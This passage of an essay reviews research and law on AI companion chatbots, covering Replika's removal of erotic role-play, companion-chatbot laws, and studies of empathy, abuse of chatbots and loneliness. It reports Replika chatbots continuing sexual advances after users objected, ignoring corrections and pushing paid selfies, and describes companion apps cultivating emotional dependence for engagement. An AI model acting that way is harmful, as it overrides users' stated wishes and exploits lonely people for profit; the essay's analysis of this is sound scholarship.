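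Bryson was less sympathetic. The users' heartbreak reminded her of songs in which a man kills his unfaithful lover, and she was offended that people thought near-total control was compatible with love. This is a fair criticism of anyone who wants a partner incapable of refusal. It seems too hard on Butterworth, though, because a company had edited Lily Rose and she had not decided anything herself. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), which treats the removal as a natural experiment, proposes a more charitable explanation, that users perceived a break in their companion's identity. On this account they were mourning the companion they had known, much as McCarroll said that "the person I knew is gone."

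Bryson made a better argument for the update. Some users had been shocked to find that their chatbots reproduced the abusive relationships they had turned to Replika to escape, and she saw the change as the responsible self-governance that many people want from AI companies. She compared the regulation of AI to family law, in which one party's distress can't alone determine what the others owe. The company could still have handled the change better, for instance by warning its subscribers or letting them choose.

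### When the user is the one imposed upon

Other Replika users had the opposite problem, unwanted sexual behaviour from the chatbot. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 English-language Google Play reviews of the app, posted between September 2017 and October 2023. They discarded very short and very long reviews and kept the 35,105 with a negative tone. They used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to pick out complaints of this behaviour. Human annotators rejected 240 of the 1,040 it found, leaving 800.

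Most of these people had wanted a friend or something like a therapist. They complained that the chatbot carried on after they objected (177 reviews), sent or asked for unwanted photographs (106), or ignored their attempts to correct it (85). Another 93 described the advances as a marketing scheme. A columnist for UnHerd had a similar experience in March 2023. Within five minutes, a free Replika called Kai was offering her paid selfies. When she asked for an argument instead of constant agreement, Kai treated the request as an invitation to erotic role-play.

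The 800 reviews make up about 2 per cent of the negative ones, but this doesn't show how many users had the problem. Dissatisfied customers are more likely to write reviews, and many people never review an app. The researchers also checked the reviews flagged by the model more thoroughly than the rest, so they may have missed some complaints. The study does establish that more than a handful of users had the problem.

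Namvarpour and colleagues start from research on online harassment rather than the debate about sex robots, but their findings bear directly on Richardson's claim that only the buyer's needs count. A user who has to keep refusing a chatbot's sexual advances is a buyer whose needs are not given enough weight, and the chatbot has no needs of its own to put first. If the advances are there to sell pictures and subscriptions, the company's viewpoint prevails.

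Muldoon and Parke develop this idea without citing Richardson. They take their title from the theorist Lauren Berlant, who used "cruel optimism" for an attachment to something that promises happiness but stands in its way. They argue that AI companions attract lonely people with a promise of closeness, while companies profit from keeping them engaged. A user who recovers from loneliness may cancel, whereas one who becomes emotionally dependent on the companion to a harmful degree brings in more money and data. They call this the engagement-wellbeing paradox.

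They also describe the relationship as one-sided, but in almost the reverse of Richardson's sense. Richardson sees being the only one who counts as a subject as the client's privilege, whereas Muldoon and Parke see it as the user's weakness, because he alone can get hurt. He confides in a system that has nothing at stake, and its developers can change its personality or add new charges without his consent. Muldoon and Parke cite an investment firm's estimate that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use, and that advertising like that on social media could raise this fivefold. The apps could use what people confide in them to recommend products.

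Muldoon and Parke argue from companies' incentives and do not measure how the apps affect users' wellbeing. They concede that a company can also make money by offering something users value, and that the harmful pattern does not affect everyone. Replika's update fits poorly with the simplest version of their theory, since a company interested only in engagement would be unlikely to remove a feature that sold subscriptions. But the update supports their point about control, because users depended on the company's decisions even when it was trying, by its own account, to behave responsibly.

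### If the company fails

A company can also fail. Character.AI, which lets users talk to a wide range of artificial characters, had 65 million visits in January 2023, and investors soon valued it at about $1 billion, according to Tong's source. It has since faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used it.

If a companion company went bankrupt, its users' conversations could be sold. An adult user who wanted to keep the companion he knew would have some reason to want the buyer to receive his chats, because without them the character might seem like a stranger. But the transfer would also give his private conversations to a company he did not choose.

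If the company behind an AI companion goes bankrupt, the companion can be sold to the highest bidder, along with everything the user has told it. A human partner can betray a confidence but can't be sold in this way. Richardson's term "property relations" fits this case better than most, although the property includes the user's own words.

### What companion-chatbot laws require

California's Senate Bill 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is artificial. The operator must also have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide or self-harm, including referring users to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it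 must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors. Users injured by a violation can sue.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for suicidal users, and it extends the three-hourly reminders to adults. Washington State's House Bill 2225, from the 2026 session, goes further for minors by targeting manipulative techniques that keep them attached, such as praising them excessively or imitating a romance.

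Washington's bill comes closest to addressing Richardson's concerns, because it treats a simulated romance as a possible harm in itself, though only for children. The reminders in California and New York reflect the more liberal idea that an attachment is acceptable if users know what they are attached to. They would have done little for Butterworth, who knew that Lily Rose was a chatbot. An early version of the California bill would also have restricted rewards designed to keep users engaged, the practice that worries Muldoon and Parke, but legislators removed that provision.

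The California and New York laws do not address how AI girlfriends represent women, or chatbots that keep propositioning an adult who wants a friend. They also would not have required Replika to warn Butterworth before it changed Lily Rose, and they would not let users block a bankrupt company from selling their conversations.

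## Do AI companions weaken empathy and human ties?

The campaign claims that sex robots would reduce human empathy, which would also affect people who may never touch one, such as a user's wife, friends and colleagues. Applied to AI companions, this claim implies that people who spend their evenings with a chatbot will treat others worse or see less of them. Researchers can test that, but no experiment could settle whether a machine counts as a partner.

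### Richardson's argument about empathy

In her 2015 paper, Richardson described empathy as the ability to notice what someone else really thinks and feels, take it into account and respond to it. She relied on Simon Baron-Cohen, a psychologist known for his work on autism, who calls empathy the "glue" of the social world because it leads us to help others and stops us from hurting them. By her account, he also argued that men have less empathy than women, citing as evidence that men commit most murders and sexual abuse and make up most of the people who use prostitutes.

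Richardson's other evidence came from a 2009 report, co-written by Julie Bindel, on men who buy sex. One man said, "I feel sorry for these girls but this is what I want". Richardson concluded that prostitution encourages buyers to turn off their empathy, and that robots modelled on prostitution would reinforce relations in which only one party counts as a human subject.

None of this shows that buying sex reduces anyone's empathy. If men with little empathy are more likely to buy sex, buyers will have less empathy than other men even if buying sex doesn't change them. Baron-Cohen compared men with women, so his work doesn't show whether buyers change over time. The man who felt sorry for the girls had noticed how they felt and went ahead anyway, so he seems to have had empathy but not acted on it. If a client can suppress his empathy for an hour, perhaps he can feel it again at home.

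Extending Richardson's argument from prostitutes to machines requires separate evidence. In her view, a chatbot has no feelings that its user could ignore, so her argument depends on spill-over, the idea that how people treat machines affects how they treat other people.

AI companions could damage human relationships in at least three ways. Users might lose practice in dealing with people who disagree with them, because the companion always gives way. Users who abuse a chatbot might be rehearsing the abuse of people. Companions might also take up time and affection that would otherwise go to friends and family. Richardson has worried longest about this kind of withdrawal. She told the technology site Alphr that it took her years to work out what would happen to human beings "if we just stopped relating to each other".

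### Do habits formed with machines carry over to people?

Guingrich and Graziano (2024), in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, explain how the way people treat chatbots might affect the way they treat each other. People understand one another by using a mental model of what a mind is like. If a chatbot seems to have a mind, its user applies the same model to it, and habits formed with the chatbot can then carry over to people. On this view, the effect depends on whether the user responds to the chatbot as if it were conscious, not on whether it is.

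Guingrich and Graziano review one experiment that gives some support to the worry about lost practice. Velez and colleagues had 184 people play a video game with a teammate and then decide how much to give a stranger. Among players with a helpful teammate, those who believed the teammate was a computer expected less in return and gave less than those who believed it was human. This suggests that people learn less about generosity from a helpful machine than from a helpful person. But Guingrich and Graziano point out that players may have seen the computer as a simple program, and that a more humanlike chatbot might have a different effect.

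A more humanlike machine could also lead people to treat each other worse. In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) showed 195 people one of two videos of the same two-legged robot, either dancing or running an obstacle course. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind, and were then somewhat more willing to support harsh treatment of employees, such as replacing factory workers' meals with shakes or housing them in tiny capsule rooms. Their average support was 3.04 on a seven-point scale, against 2.64 in the other group.

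Kim and McGill's explanation is that people who see a machine as partly human start to see humans as more like the machine. This is close to Richardson's fear that people and things will become interchangeable. In a second experiment, with 451 people, those who saw the dancing robot also rated other people as less human. But the effect reversed when participants read that the robot had X-ray and infrared vision. The robot then seemed so unlike a person that its dancing made people look more human by contrast. If the same is true of chatbots, Bryson's proposal to make AI obviously artificial would help protect other people as well as the user.

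The shifts in opinion were small and followed a short video, and both groups leaned against the harsh policies on average. The participants had no relationship with the robot, and the employees were imaginary. The study shows that a machine can change how people think about humans in general, but someone with an AI girlfriend could think slightly less of humanity and still be kind to the people he knows.

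Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024), in *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, tested whether an actual conversation with an AI affects how people judge someone else afterwards. In two experiments, they asked 1,261 people to spend two and a half minutes working with a partner on a funny caption for a photograph. Some believed the partner was an AI and others believed it was a person called Alex, but it was always OpenAI's GPT-4. The participants then rated a caption supposedly written by another person, Taylor. Those who thought they had worked with an AI rated it a little over a fifth of a standard deviation lower.

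They had also been more demanding towards their partner and treated it more as an instrument, although they were just as polite. Everyone used the same model, so the difference must have come from what they believed about their partner. However, the experiment had no group that worked alone, so perhaps talking to Alex made people kinder and talking to an AI had no effect. The researchers also took the ratings immediately afterwards, so they do not know how long the effect lasts.

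Someone in love with a chatbot may not treat it as an instrument. For *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), Pang, Wang and colleagues used the Chinese social platform rednote to recruit 30 people in romantic or intimate relationships with AI, most of them young women, and interviewed them. Six had deleted the instructions that told their partners how to behave, because they wanted them to be independent. One said that even giving their partner a prompt had come to feel "like bullying him".

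The interviewees reported different effects on how they treated people. One woman said that she used to get irritable when customers complained at work, but had learned to stay calm and empathetic by talking over her frustrations with her AI companion. Another said that she had become "more selfish and self-centered" and that her friends found her calculating. Her therapist had first suggested that she talk to an AI, but later advised her to rely on it less. She had also lost patience with her dog after getting used to a simulated pet that left no mess. These accounts address empathy more directly than the experiments do, but they are only two self-reports, and they conflict.

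A Reddit post reproduced in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) counts against the idea that AI companions stop people from feeling empathy. A Replika user knew that the companion was a program but worried about what would happen to her if they could no longer talk, and had not spoken to her for about a day because of this worry. This user arguably had too much regard for the other party, unlike the buyer Richardson describes, who has too little. The paper counts the tendency to make users protective as a potentially harmful trait, since people may feel guilty about leaving an app.

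### Abusing a chatbot: outlet or rehearsal?

Other Replika users were deliberately cruel. In *Men Are Creating AI Girlfriends and Then Verbally Abusing Them*, Bardhan (2022) reported for the news site Futurism that men were posting their abuse of chatbots on Reddit. One user threatened to uninstall the app and said that "she begged me not to". According to Fortune (2022), another admitted that he insulted his AI girlfriend, pretended to hit her, and then begged her to forgive him. Neither report shows how common this was, and people who boast on a forum are unlikely to be typical users.

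A Reddit user quoted by Fortune feared that practising abuse in private was bad for the person doing it and could lead to the abuse of real people, but he also felt that taking out aggression on a chatbot was "infinitely better than abusing a real human". Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's founder, similarly told Jezebel that "having a safe space where you can take out your anger" might be beneficial, because the user would not then do the same things in real life.

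Kuyda's defence assumes that fantasy has no bearing on real relationships, an assumption Richardson rejected in her 2015 paper. She compared the excuse that robots are only things to the defence of video games that reward players for killing prostitutes. Maria Kuznetsova, a fellow at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, argues similarly, without citing Richardson, that an AI girlfriend can never say no, so some users may practise violating boundaries that real women would defend. As evidence, she says that internet pornography has increased sexual violence. That claim is much too confident, because the studies Danaher, Earp and Sandberg reviewed had conflicting results.

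Someone who shouts at a chatbot might then shout less at people, which Guingrich and Graziano call "relief", or shout at them more, which they call "practice". They think practice is more likely, and their best evidence comes from research on catharsis, the idea that people get rid of anger by expressing it. Studies have found that venting aggression does not reduce later aggression and can increase it. Therapy can help, but it also teaches patients what to do about their anger, which a chatbot that tolerates abuse does not.

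Their other evidence comes from a study of children and voice assistants, which followed 18 families for an average of 58 weeks and found that the aggressive tone children used for commands often crept into conversations with family and friends. One parent said their son shouted when ignored because he thought people would respond to shouting as Google did. The habit clearly carried over from a machine to people, but the boy shouted because it got results, not because he enjoyed cruelty. An adult who acts out an assault on a chatbot also knows that his girlfriend will not react the same way.

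Kuyda's outlet theory therefore has little support, while the rehearsal theory has some, all of it indirect. None of this research followed men who abused AI girlfriends to see how they treated women. To study this, a company could give some abusive users a companion that objects or ends the conversation, leave the others with the usual one, and then ask the users' partners or housemates about their behaviour. If people carry habits over from chatbots, a companion that insists on courtesy might also do some good, which is another reason to take seriously Bhardwaj's proposal for machines that refuse.

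### Do companions draw people away from each other?

Withdrawal is easier to study than cruelty, because researchers can ask people how lonely they are and how much time they spend with others. These answers don't measure empathy, since someone who spends little time with others may still be very compassionate. But if Richardson is right that people develop empathy only through mutual relationships, having fewer of them should eventually affect people's empathy.

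AI companions seem to help with loneliness in the short run. In experiments by Julian De Freitas, a marketing researcher at Harvard Business School, and his colleagues, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching videos. Over a week, users also felt less lonely after sessions, largely because the chatbot made them feel heard. These results are evidence against the claim that artificial company is worthless to its users. However, a week is too short to show whether users start seeing less of their friends.

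In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games, and 155 finished. Participants filled in questionnaires about their loneliness, sense of belonging and satisfaction with their social lives, and about whether the daily task had helped or harmed their relationships. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of these measures.

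The Replika group did report a stronger wish than the other group for someone to talk to or for support after one week and again after two, though the difference had gone by the end. We would expect the opposite if chatbots satisfied people's desire for company. Perhaps the conversations reminded people of what they were missing. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike also said it had affected their relationships more. Guingrich and Graziano think this link may be cause for concern, but the effects people reported were mostly benefits.

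This is good evidence that modest daily use of Replika does not isolate an ordinary adult within three weeks. The participants were paid to take part and had not sought an artificial partner, so the evidence is less applicable to Travis Butterworth, who chose his companion and spent three years with her.

In a larger trial published in 2025, Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured emotional dependence on the chatbot as well as loneliness, time spent socialising with people and problematic use. People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less.

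The researchers randomly assigned the kind of conversation but let people talk for longer than the daily minimum, so the result about heavy use is a correlation. Loneliness may have led people to talk to ChatGPT for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT left people lonelier than they would otherwise have been.

For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They asked how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. Heavy users at the start tended to be heavy users a year later, and had also come to use chatbots more for companionship. At the second survey, people who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and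 those who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

We would expect this if companions were replacing people, but Zhang and colleagues asked about time with others only in the second survey, so they cannot show that it fell after chatbot use rose. Someone who moved to a new city and lost touch with friends might well turn to Character.AI. The association was also weak. People whose use was one standard deviation more intense spent, on average, about a sixth of a standard deviation less time with others. Three of the six statements in the well-being questionnaire were about loneliness, belonging and support from others, so people with busier social lives would naturally score higher.

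The study also did not focus on AI girlfriends. Fewer than 4 per cent of those still using chatbots described them as romantic or intimate partners. Heavier users were less likely to return for the second survey, so the researchers may have missed some of the people most relevant to their question.

Most research on loneliness leaves out the effect on people close to the user. Zhang and colleagues point out that when a man spends his evenings with a chatbot, his friends lose his company too. He may be content while his wife is lonelier than before, and a questionnaire about his own well-being would not measure her loneliness. This is a better argument for Richardson's position than her evidence about prostitutes' clients, because it doesn't require the user to become callous or unhappy. But it applies only if he would otherwise have spent the evening with his wife, so it doesn't apply to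 a widower who would otherwise have watched television. Knox and colleagues include a similar comparison in their definition of harm, which requires that someone be worse off than they would have been without the companion or with a more responsibly designed one.

At least eight of the 30 users Pang and colleagues interviewed said relying on an AI had made them less motivated to see friends and family. One now sent his AI companion pictures of good food or scenery before showing them to anyone close to him. But ten of the 30 also had human partners, and one of these said her relationship had improved once the AI relieved some of her stress.

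Pang and colleagues attribute the difference to an "AI amplifier effect", in which a companion intensifies whatever emotional state its user brings to it, so people who are recovering get better and people who are avoiding others avoid them more. The interviews fit this explanation, but almost any interviews would, because the researchers learned which way each person had been heading only after the fact. It is also unclear which outcomes are good. One woman proudly said that she no longer needed to rely on "any men or friends". The researchers count this as empowerment, but Richardson would count it as harm, and the woman is also one of the eight who had become less interested in seeing people.

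Emotional dependence may also outlast a particular app. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed companion users for a month while they talked to a chatbot not designed for companionship. Their feelings about their own companions strongly predicted how they saw the new chatbot, and from the third week their responses to the two became more alike. This suggests that a user who deletes Replika could become similarly attached to a general-purpose assistant.

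Teenagers may be harmed most if companions replace people, since they are still learning how to make and keep friends. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children's use of media, estimated in 2025 that 52 per cent of US teenagers used AI companions at least a few times a month, according to Knox and colleagues. But neither Zhang and colleagues nor Guingrich and Graziano included anyone under 18, so their results cannot show how companions affect teenagers' friendships.
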